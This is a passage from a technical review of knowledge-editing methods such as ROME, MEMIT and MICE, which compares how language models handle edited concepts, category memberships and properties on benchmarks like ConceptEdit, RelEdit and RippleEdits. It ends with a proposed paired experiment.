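All of those results come from single edits, with the model reset after each one. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used ROME to make up to 200 ConceptEdit edits one after another on Llama-2 7B, then tested all of them on the final model.

| Edits made | New definitions recalled | Unrelated definitions unchanged |
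|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2% | 35.7% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 19.9% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 5.7% |
| 200 | 10.1% | 5.3% |

Ma and colleagues report that ROME still performed fairly well after 100 ordinary fact edits, and that concept edits also damaged the model's general abilities sooner than fact edits did. They trace the damage to the edited matrix's condition number, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, which roughly measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different inputs. Each edit adds to the matrix, and the largest singular value grows until a further edit can disturb many stored facts. Their method, PRUNE, shrinks the largest components of the accumulated changes. With it, the model still recalled 35.8% of the definitions after 200 edits.

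A gap between facts and definitions persists in newer models. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, made 4,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, the model recalled 90% of the facts from CounterFact but 70% of the definitions from ConceptEdit. Their own method rotates the matrix instead of adding to it, which leaves the condition number unchanged. With that method, the figures were 99% and 79%. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar gap. Several people worked on both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. The comparison also includes no membership scores.

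Ma and colleagues conclude that conceptual knowledge is harder to edit because it is more abstract. Longer answers could also explain the difficulty. ROME has to find one vector that triggers a whole definition, about 13 tokens on average, while a CounterFact edit usually needs only a name. Inserting ordinary facts with equally long answers would show how much of the difference is specific to categories.

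### What RelEdit adds

ConceptEdit only tests whether old members leave the category. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same number of categories and the same kinds of swap, but also tests whether new members join and whether the category moves to a new place in the hierarchy. One of its edits gives "island" the definition "athlete who plays American football".

| Test | Question | Expected answer |
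|---|---|---|
| Old members | Does Saba Island belong to the category island? | No |
| New members | Does Adam Bisnowaty (a football player) belong to the category island? | Yes |
| Unrelated members | Does the space station Salyut 6 belong to the category space station? | Same as before |
| Superclass | Does island belong to the superclass species? | Yes, because DBpedia classes people under species |

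For swaps across superclasses, the researchers also asked whether the redefined category and the one that supplied its definition share a superclass. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B with swaps within a superclass. The last row is MICE, the researchers' own method.

| | Definition recalled | Old members dropped | New members accepted | Unrelated members unchanged | Superclass correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
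| Fine-tuning | 47.02% | 15.93% | 11.06% | 90.49% | 49.78% |
| MEND | 93.17% | 14.38% | 11.50% | 89.82% | 52.21% |
| ROME | 99.66% | 40.71% | 19.47% | 92.70% | 65.27% |
| MEMIT | 96.86% | 34.07% | 25.66% | 91.15% | 64.82% |
| In-context | 89.35% | 6.86% | 38.50% | 89.82% | 84.51% |
| MICE | 92.32% | 18.32% | 45.58% | 93.15% | 86.74% |

After a ROME edit, the model recalls the new definition almost perfectly, but it drops only two in five old members and accepts only one in five new ones. (Fine-tuning scores much lower on definitions than it did in ConceptEdit because the two studies used different versions of it.)

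The superclass scores for these swaps don't measure change, because an unedited model already has the right answer. If "soldier" is given the definition of "jockey", for example, its superclass stays the same. When the new definition comes from a different superclass, the answer has to change, and ROME's score falls to 49.34%. Niu and colleagues found a similar drop in Mistral 7B, from 91.1% to 77.7% averaged over four editors, and attribute it to related concepts lying closer together inside the model. But the drop could just as well occur because only swaps across superclasses require a new answer.

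### A model that answers yes to everything

On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored 98.23% for accepting new members but only 0.22% for dropping old ones. The edited model answered "Yes" for 98.23% of the new members and 99.78% of the old ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

Answering "Yes" by habit also raises scores on most of the other tests. "Yes" is the right answer to the superclass questions, where this model scored 93.81%, and to the published examples about unrelated members, where it scored 98.67%. A model that answered "Yes" to every question would therefore do very well on three of the four tests, while one that always answered "No" would score 100% for dropping old members.

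Subtracting a model's percentage of "Yes" answers for old members from its percentage for new ones shows whether its answers favor members that fit the new definition. This difference equals the sum of the two published scores minus 100.

| Model and editor | "Yes" for old members | "Yes" for new members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 99.8% | 98.2% | −1.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 59.3% | 19.5% | −39.8 |
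| Llama-2 7B, in-context | 93.1% | 38.5% | −54.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, MICE | 81.7% | 45.6% | −36.1 |
| GPT-J, MICE | 82.6% | 97.7% | +15.1 |

A complete swap would give a difference of +100. For swaps within a superclass, the difference is negative for all 20 combinations of the four main models and the five existing editors, meaning that every edited model was more likely to accept the members it should have dropped than the ones it should have gained.

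We can't tell whether MEND's −1.6 is a better result than ROME's −39.8 without the unedited models' scores, which Niu and colleagues don't give. An unedited model that answers questions about its categories correctly would score close to −100, so a ROME edit that brought it to −39.8 would have changed a lot of answers. An unedited model that answers "Yes" to everything would already score about 0.

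### Recovering part of the missing baseline

Comparing RelEdit with ConceptEdit gives some of those scores for old members. RelEdit counts every old member that the edited model rejects, while ConceptEdit subtracts those that the model already rejected before the edit. The two papers report identical definition scores for ROME on GPT-J, so they seem to describe the same edits. RelEdit reports that 32.74% of old members were dropped, while ConceptEdit reports 14.16%. The gap of 18.58 points is the same for MEMIT and in-context editing, apart from rounding. It corresponds to 84 of the 452 members, which GPT-J must have rejected before editing and which make up more than half of ROME's score in RelEdit.

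In GPT-2 XL, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.22 points, or one member. MEND's score is exactly the same, so MEND probably did not change this model's answers about old members. It is still unknown how many new members the unedited GPT-2 XL would have accepted, but it could easily have been most of them.

Unedited GPT-J rejected 84 old members, but after in-context editing, which put the wrong definition in the prompt, it rejected only two. Wang and colleagues call the resulting score of −18.14% "somewhat peculiar". Perhaps mentioning the category in the prompt made "Yes" more likely, regardless of the definition.

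The bias also complicates Niu and colleagues' claim that larger models handle these questions better. With in-context editing, the smallest Qwen2 model (0.5 billion weights) accepted 96% of new members and the 7-billion version accepted only 68%, while neither rejected more than about 1% of old ones. Accepting fewer new members lowers the larger model's score, but may reflect better knowledge of what those things are.

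### MICE: looking the definition up

MICE (memory-based in-context editing) leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the edited definitions in a separate list. It answers a question in four steps.

1. The model picks out the categories that the question mentions and writes a tentative definition of each.
2. A search tool finds the closest category in the list of edits.
3. The model checks whether the stored definition contradicts its own, and uses the stored one if so.
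4. The model answers the original question with the corrected definitions in the prompt.

Niu and colleagues illustrate this with an edit that redefines gender from "a binary classification based on biological sex" to a personal identity that also involves psychology. When asked whether gender belongs to the category psychology, the model retrieves the new definition, defines psychology as the study of mind and behaviour, and answers "Yes". This is a slightly poor example, because a personal identity is something psychologists study, not a kind of study. The model could be answering "Yes" because the two definitions share a topic.

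On Llama-2, MICE got the model to accept 45.58% of new members, more than any other method, and did best on superclasses. But it removed fewer than half as many old members as ROME. After editing with MICE, GPT-J accepted 97.74% of new members and rejected 17.38% of old ones, no more than it had rejected before editing. Unlike all the other scores, those for MICE aren't multiples of 1/452, so the researchers may have scored it differently, which could explain small differences between MICE and the other methods.

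MICE had mixed results even though it puts the correct definition in the prompt. If Llama-2 still classifies Saba Island as an island, the reason can't be that the editor failed to change the right weights. Llama-2 also tended not to use a new category in TAXI, even when the prompt stated it.

Niu and colleagues also tried adding the memberships directly. They had a language model guess the name of the category that the new definition describes and list some of its members, then used MEMIT to insert this information along with the definition. Both membership scores rose, especially for swaps across superclasses, as one would expect if the model stores at least some membership facts separately from the definition. But adding memberships directly gives up much of the appeal of editing a definition, which was that the memberships would update automatically.

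### Changing a category or changing a word

If someone decides to use the word "island" for football players, the sentence "Saba is an island" becomes false, even though Saba is still land surrounded by water and one could still truthfully call it an isle. Because the edit changes only the meaning of a word, there would be no reason to alter a model's hierarchy of places, if it is sound, except to rename one of its categories.

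Real changes to a category's criteria rarely replace one meaning completely with another. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto dropped out and the other eight planets stayed. Niu and colleagues' diagram of the new gender definition in RelEdit likewise keeps male and female in the category and adds non-binary. Yet the rule they use to score old members would require the edited model to deny that male is a gender. That rule fits a complete replacement, but not the kind of revision they give as the reason for editing concepts.

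Even when a category's definition is completely replaced, some old members may qualify under the new one. A soldier can also ride in horse races, so redefining "military person" as a jockey doesn't necessarily remove every soldier from the category. This matters most for swaps within a superclass, where the two categories are more likely to overlap.

Niu and colleagues left out words with several meanings because existing editors overwrite the original meaning. But an edit could give a word a second meaning even if it had only one before. A model that had learned both senses of "island" would correctly accept both Saba and Adam Bisnowaty as islands, but its scores would look the same as those of a model that says "Yes" to everything. Asking whether Salyut 6 is an island could distinguish the two models. Salyut 6 is neither surrounded by water nor an American football player, so only the model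 that says "Yes" to everything should say "Yes" here. RelEdit's questions about unrelated members don't distinguish the models, because they pair Salyut 6 with its own category.

The members' names are also a problem. All three old members in the published island example have "Island" in their names, so a model can answer without knowing anything about them. ROME's edit may take effect inside the name, since the last token of "Saba Island" could produce a key similar to the one it changed. To test whether an edit has altered more than a word, one could ask the model whether Saba is an isle, or whether people can reach it on foot. If those answers change too, the edit has damaged the model's knowledge of the place.

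## Changing a property and checking the category and the other properties

Nobody seems to have published the reverse of the TAXI test, which would edit one property of a kind and then check its category and other properties. For example, a researcher could edit a model so that it completes "Penguins can" with "fly", then check whether it still classifies a penguin as a bird and still answers that penguins have feathers and lay eggs. The nearest evidence comes from edits to everyday facts and to facts about people and places.

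### What one changed property should change

A flying penguin would still be a bird, and a more typical one. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares human categories with those of language models, draws on two psychological findings that explain why. Rosch argued in 1973 that categories form around typical members, not around features that every member shares. McCloskey and Glucksberg found in 1978 that membership is a matter of degree. A dress is a typical piece of clothing, while a plaster is a doubtful one. Changing one feature therefore usually makes a thing a better or worse example of its category without removing it from the category.

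Some properties determine category membership, so a shape with four sides can't be a triangle. Feathers are a harder case. The edit "penguins have no feathers" conflicts with the combination of "every bird has feathers" and "a penguin is a bird". One of these two facts must be given up, and the edit doesn't determine which. *EVEDIT* (2024) gives each edit a "deduction anchor", a set of existing facts that stay true after the edit. If the anchor contains "every bird has feathers", a penguin is no longer a bird, whereas if it contains "a penguin is a bird", some birds have no feathers. Without an anchor, researchers can't score the answer "bird" as right or wrong.

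### Hints about the category

In Meng and colleagues' *Sonic Drift 2* example, editing a video game's developer also changed the game's category. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which searches models' free writing for unplanned differences, reports a similar case. In one knowledge-editing comparison, one model mostly described a group of people as entertainers, while the other described them as exiles, prisoners or assassination victims. Neither example shows how often such changes happen.

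Gupta, Mondal and colleagues come closest to a systematic test in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023). They had GPT-2 judge whether short statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil" and "Furnishings make noise", were true. GPT-2 XL started near chance, so they fine-tuned it until it was right about three-quarters of the time on each of two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q. They then corrected its remaining mistakes with a version of MEMIT that can edit at the subject, verb or object.

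Afterwards, they checked whether the model accepted reasons for the corrected answer. When the correction was that furnishings do not make noise, the reasons were "Furnishings are inanimate objects", a category fact, and "Inanimate objects cannot make noise". On 20Q, the model accepted 39% of these reasons before editing and 38% to 42% afterwards. On PEP3k, it accepted 31% before and 31% to 36% afterwards.

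So correcting a property hardly affected these answers. But the scores combine category facts with properties such as "Sunglasses have dark lenses", and a fact doesn't have to imply the reason for it. For example, someone can learn that furnishings are silent without learning why.

### Side effects depend on where the edit goes

Gupta and colleagues also tested facts that should stay the same. For instance, editing "Sunglasses block sun" should not change the model's answers about "Trees block sun" or "Sunglasses block rain". The table shows how often GPT-2 XL's answers stayed the same.

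| Place of the edit | PEP3k: other subject | PEP3k: same subject, other object | 20Q: other subject | 20Q: same subject, other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 81% | 64% | 87% | 71% |
| Verb | 59% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Object | 58% | 58% | 76% | 92% |

Edits at the subject mostly disturbed other facts about that subject. On 20Q, edits at the object mostly disturbed other statements that shared the object. A side effect can therefore reflect the word at which the researcher made the edit rather than which facts the model stores together. The lowest scores are also worse than they look, because there are only two possible answers and a model that answered at random after the edit would still keep half of its old ones.

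### RippleEdits: what should change and what should stay

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which sorts the consequences of an edit into six criteria. The paper's main example adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The last column gives invented equivalents for an edit that adds grass to what penguins eat.

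| Criterion | Prince | Penguins |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's siblings include Prince | Animals that eat grass include penguins |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | Penguins eat something green |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas | The bird on the cover of a Penguin paperback eats grass |
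| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Nicholas | Members of the family Spheniscidae eat grass |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Penguins still eat fish |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same | A penguin is still a bird and still has feathers |

The question about the penguin's category belongs under relation specificity, which covers other facts about the subject that the edit should not affect. Deciding which facts those are can be difficult even for people. For an edit that makes Nicholas a sibling of Prince, Cohen and colleagues list Prince's mother as a fact that should stay the same, but they also describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would replace Prince's mother with Nicholas's.

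The edits cover 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit. The researchers scored only successful edits, and only questions based on facts the model knew beforehand. An editor without side effects would therefore score 100% on relation specificity. The table shows averages over the three groups of edits. The first three columns are for GPT-2 XL, and the last is for in-context editing of the much larger GPT-3.

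| | MEND | ROME | MEMIT | In-context, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation specificity | 34% | 38% | 39% | 86% |
| Logical generalisation | 39% | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| Compositionality I | 17% | 38% | 35% | 90% |
| Compositionality II | 14% | 38% | 39% | 82% |

Subject aliasing scores were at least 87% for every model and editor. Preservation is harder to judge because there was only about one preservation question for every two edits.

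After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 38% of the questions about other facts it had stored about the subject. It may still have stored some of the facts it got wrong, because the researchers looked for the answer in up to 20 tokens of free text, and a model that generates irrelevant text can fail this test without having lost the fact. ROME's "essence drift" penalty could also preserve category answers better than average.

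Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers for each combination of model and editor, a kind of breakdown that TAXI lacks. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, only 27% of the errors repeated the old object, while 31% were non-answers such as "unknown" and 42% were other wrong or irrelevant text. For a fact that should stay the same, the old object is the correct answer, so it can't appear among the errors. If the sample included questions about such facts, the 27% understates how often implied facts failed to change.

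### Other facts about the same subject in a newer model

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether editing one fact about a subject changes unrelated facts about it. For example, editing who is president of the United States should not change the model's answer about the country's capital. The paper also reports the unedited models' scores.

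| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.8% | 87.6% | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.9% | 65.9% | 62.8% |
| ROME | 49.5% | 50.3% | 53.0% |
| MEMIT | 49.6% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.4% | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| DiKE | 55.0% | 71.3% | 70.6% |

The damage is smaller than in RippleEdits, but the two tests use different facts and scoring. ROME still lowered Llama 3's score by 28 points, and even AlphaEdit lowered it by 15. AlphaEdit protects a general sample of keys, but it can still change other facts that depend on the edited subject's key.

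DiKE, the researchers' own editor, trains a small network to split the subject's activation into a part relevant to the edited relation and a part relevant to the subject's other facts. It then changes the first part while penalising changes to the second. If *W*<sub>3</sub> is the matrix that reads the second part from the subject's activation, DiKE multiplies a MEMIT-style update by

(*W*<sub>3</sub><sup>T</sup>*W*<sub>3</sub> + *I*)<sup>−1</sup>

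where *I* is the identity matrix. Along a direction that *W*<sub>3</sub> stretches by a factor σ, this divides the update by 1 + σ². A direction that *W*<sub>3</sub> ignores gets the full change, while a direction with σ = 3 gets only a tenth of it.

DiKE preserved the most facts in all three models, even though only about 1% of the test subjects had appeared in its training. This is some evidence of separable directions, meaning that one fact about a subject can change along directions that matter less for its other facts. But the facts were about birthplaces, awards and capitals, and Llama 3 still lost 10 points.

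### Several edits to one subject

To make a model treat a labrador as a cat in every respect, one might edit the labrador's category, then its sound, then the name for its young. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that later edits to the same subject can undo earlier ones. Their dataset, S2RKE, has 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. They tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, comparing several edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects.

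ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and an editor that targets individual neurons showed little difference, but they were less effective to begin with. To check that later edits caused the drop, Duan and colleagues compared sequences in which the first and last edits shared a subject with sequences in which they did not. The first edit scored much lower when the two shared a subject.

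They blame the methods' over-reliance on the subject. Editing the team of "James" and then his citizenship produces almost identical keys. With ROME, the second edit makes that key return a new value, and the procedure doesn't require the new value to preserve the first edit.

MEMIT can make both edits at once, but a matrix can't return two values for one key. Suppose the keys are identical, the current value is *v*, and the edits call for *v* + *d*<sub>1</sub> and *v* + *d*<sub>2</sub>. Ignoring the old facts, the value *x* that minimises

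‖*x* − (*v* + *d*<sub>1</sub>)‖² + ‖*x* − (*v* + *d*<sub>2</sub>)‖²

is *v* + (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>)/2. Each edit gets half of its intended change, plus half of the other's. That may be enough if the two changes don't conflict, but with more edits each one gets a smaller share.

These results concern facts that an editor has just inserted. A fact learned in training may be harder to disrupt, since several layers can contribute to it, so S2RKE doesn't show how easily inserting "penguins can fly" would disrupt "a penguin is a bird".

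### Hidden facts and popular facts

An answer that disappears after an edit may still be in the model. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT work by causing excessive attention, which suppresses the original facts without erasing them. A sparse mask on the weights, trained on a small set of edits, could recover the original answers for other edited facts. If the same mask also restored a penguin's other properties after an edit, the edit would have interfered with retrieving them rather than removed them.

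Side effects can also reach well beyond the edited subject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, fine-tuned four recent Qwen and Gemma models on false facts. They then asked questions that the models had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links away in a graph of about 430,000 facts. Across some 139,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, about 36% of the answers became wrong.

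Answers shared by many facts were the most vulnerable. "Bird" is the answer to a category question about thousands of species, so "a penguin is a bird" might be more at risk than a property with a rarer answer. This is an extrapolation, because the study groups facts by popularity, not by whether they concern categories or properties.

### What carries over to kinds

Most of these studies edit facts about named people and places. ROME and similar editors find the key for "penguin" in the same way as the key for "Prince", so we should expect a penguin edit to disturb other facts about penguins too. The size of the effect could be quite different, because a model might be able to infer that penguins have feathers from their being birds, even if the edit disrupted the stored fact. It couldn't infer Prince's profession from his being human. A kind also has members, unlike a person, so the edit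 "Penguins can fly" should extend to emperor penguins.

### A paired experiment

To compare the two directions fairly, a researcher would edit each kind's category and, separately, one of its properties, then ask the same questions after each edit.

1. Choose kinds for which the original model answers consistently. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) tested BERT and GPT-2 on 31 animals and found that small changes in wording could change the category. In one case, horses were mammals but a horse was a bird. Any kind with such unstable answers should be left out.
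2. Make two edits that point towards the same alternative, starting from the original model each time. For a penguin, these could be "is a fish" instead of "is a bird", and "has scales" instead of "has feathers". Add "can fly" as an edit that should not change the category, and state in advance which facts stay fixed.
3. Include both anatomy and behaviour among the properties. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, cite evidence that people treat them differently. People extend an anatomical property more readily from goldfish to sharks than from wolves to sharks, but this isn't so for a behavioural one.
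4. Make the edits equally strong. Use the same layer and token, choose new answers of similar length and initial probability, and stop each edit once its answer reaches the same probability. Run ROME both with and without its category penalty.
5. After each edit, ask about the category, the edited property and an unrelated fact about the same kind, such as where penguins live.

The margin for a question is ln *p*(old answer) − ln *p*(alternative). Spillover is the fall in an untargeted question's margin divided by the fall in the targeted question's margin. The following result is invented.

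| Edit | Fall for category | Fall for body covering | Fall for unrelated fact | Spillover to the other question | Spillover to the unrelated fact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird to fish | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Feathers to scales | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6/6 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Here, editing the category changes the body covering more than general damage to the subject would explain, but editing the property does not change the category by more than such damage would explain. We would expect this if the model infers feathers from "bird", as in Collins and Quillian's network. In a feature model, editing a property should also change the category, and editing feathers should change it more than editing flight. If both differences were near zero but the unrelated fact changed a lot, the editor would only be damaging whatever the model stores about penguins.

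Word association could also produce spillover, because "scales" and "fish" often appear together. To check for this, the researcher could measure whether the edits raise the probability of words such as "net" and "hook", which often appear near "fish" in text but are neither categories nor properties of fish. As in the proposed reanalysis of TAXI, the researcher should compute error margins by resampling whole kinds.
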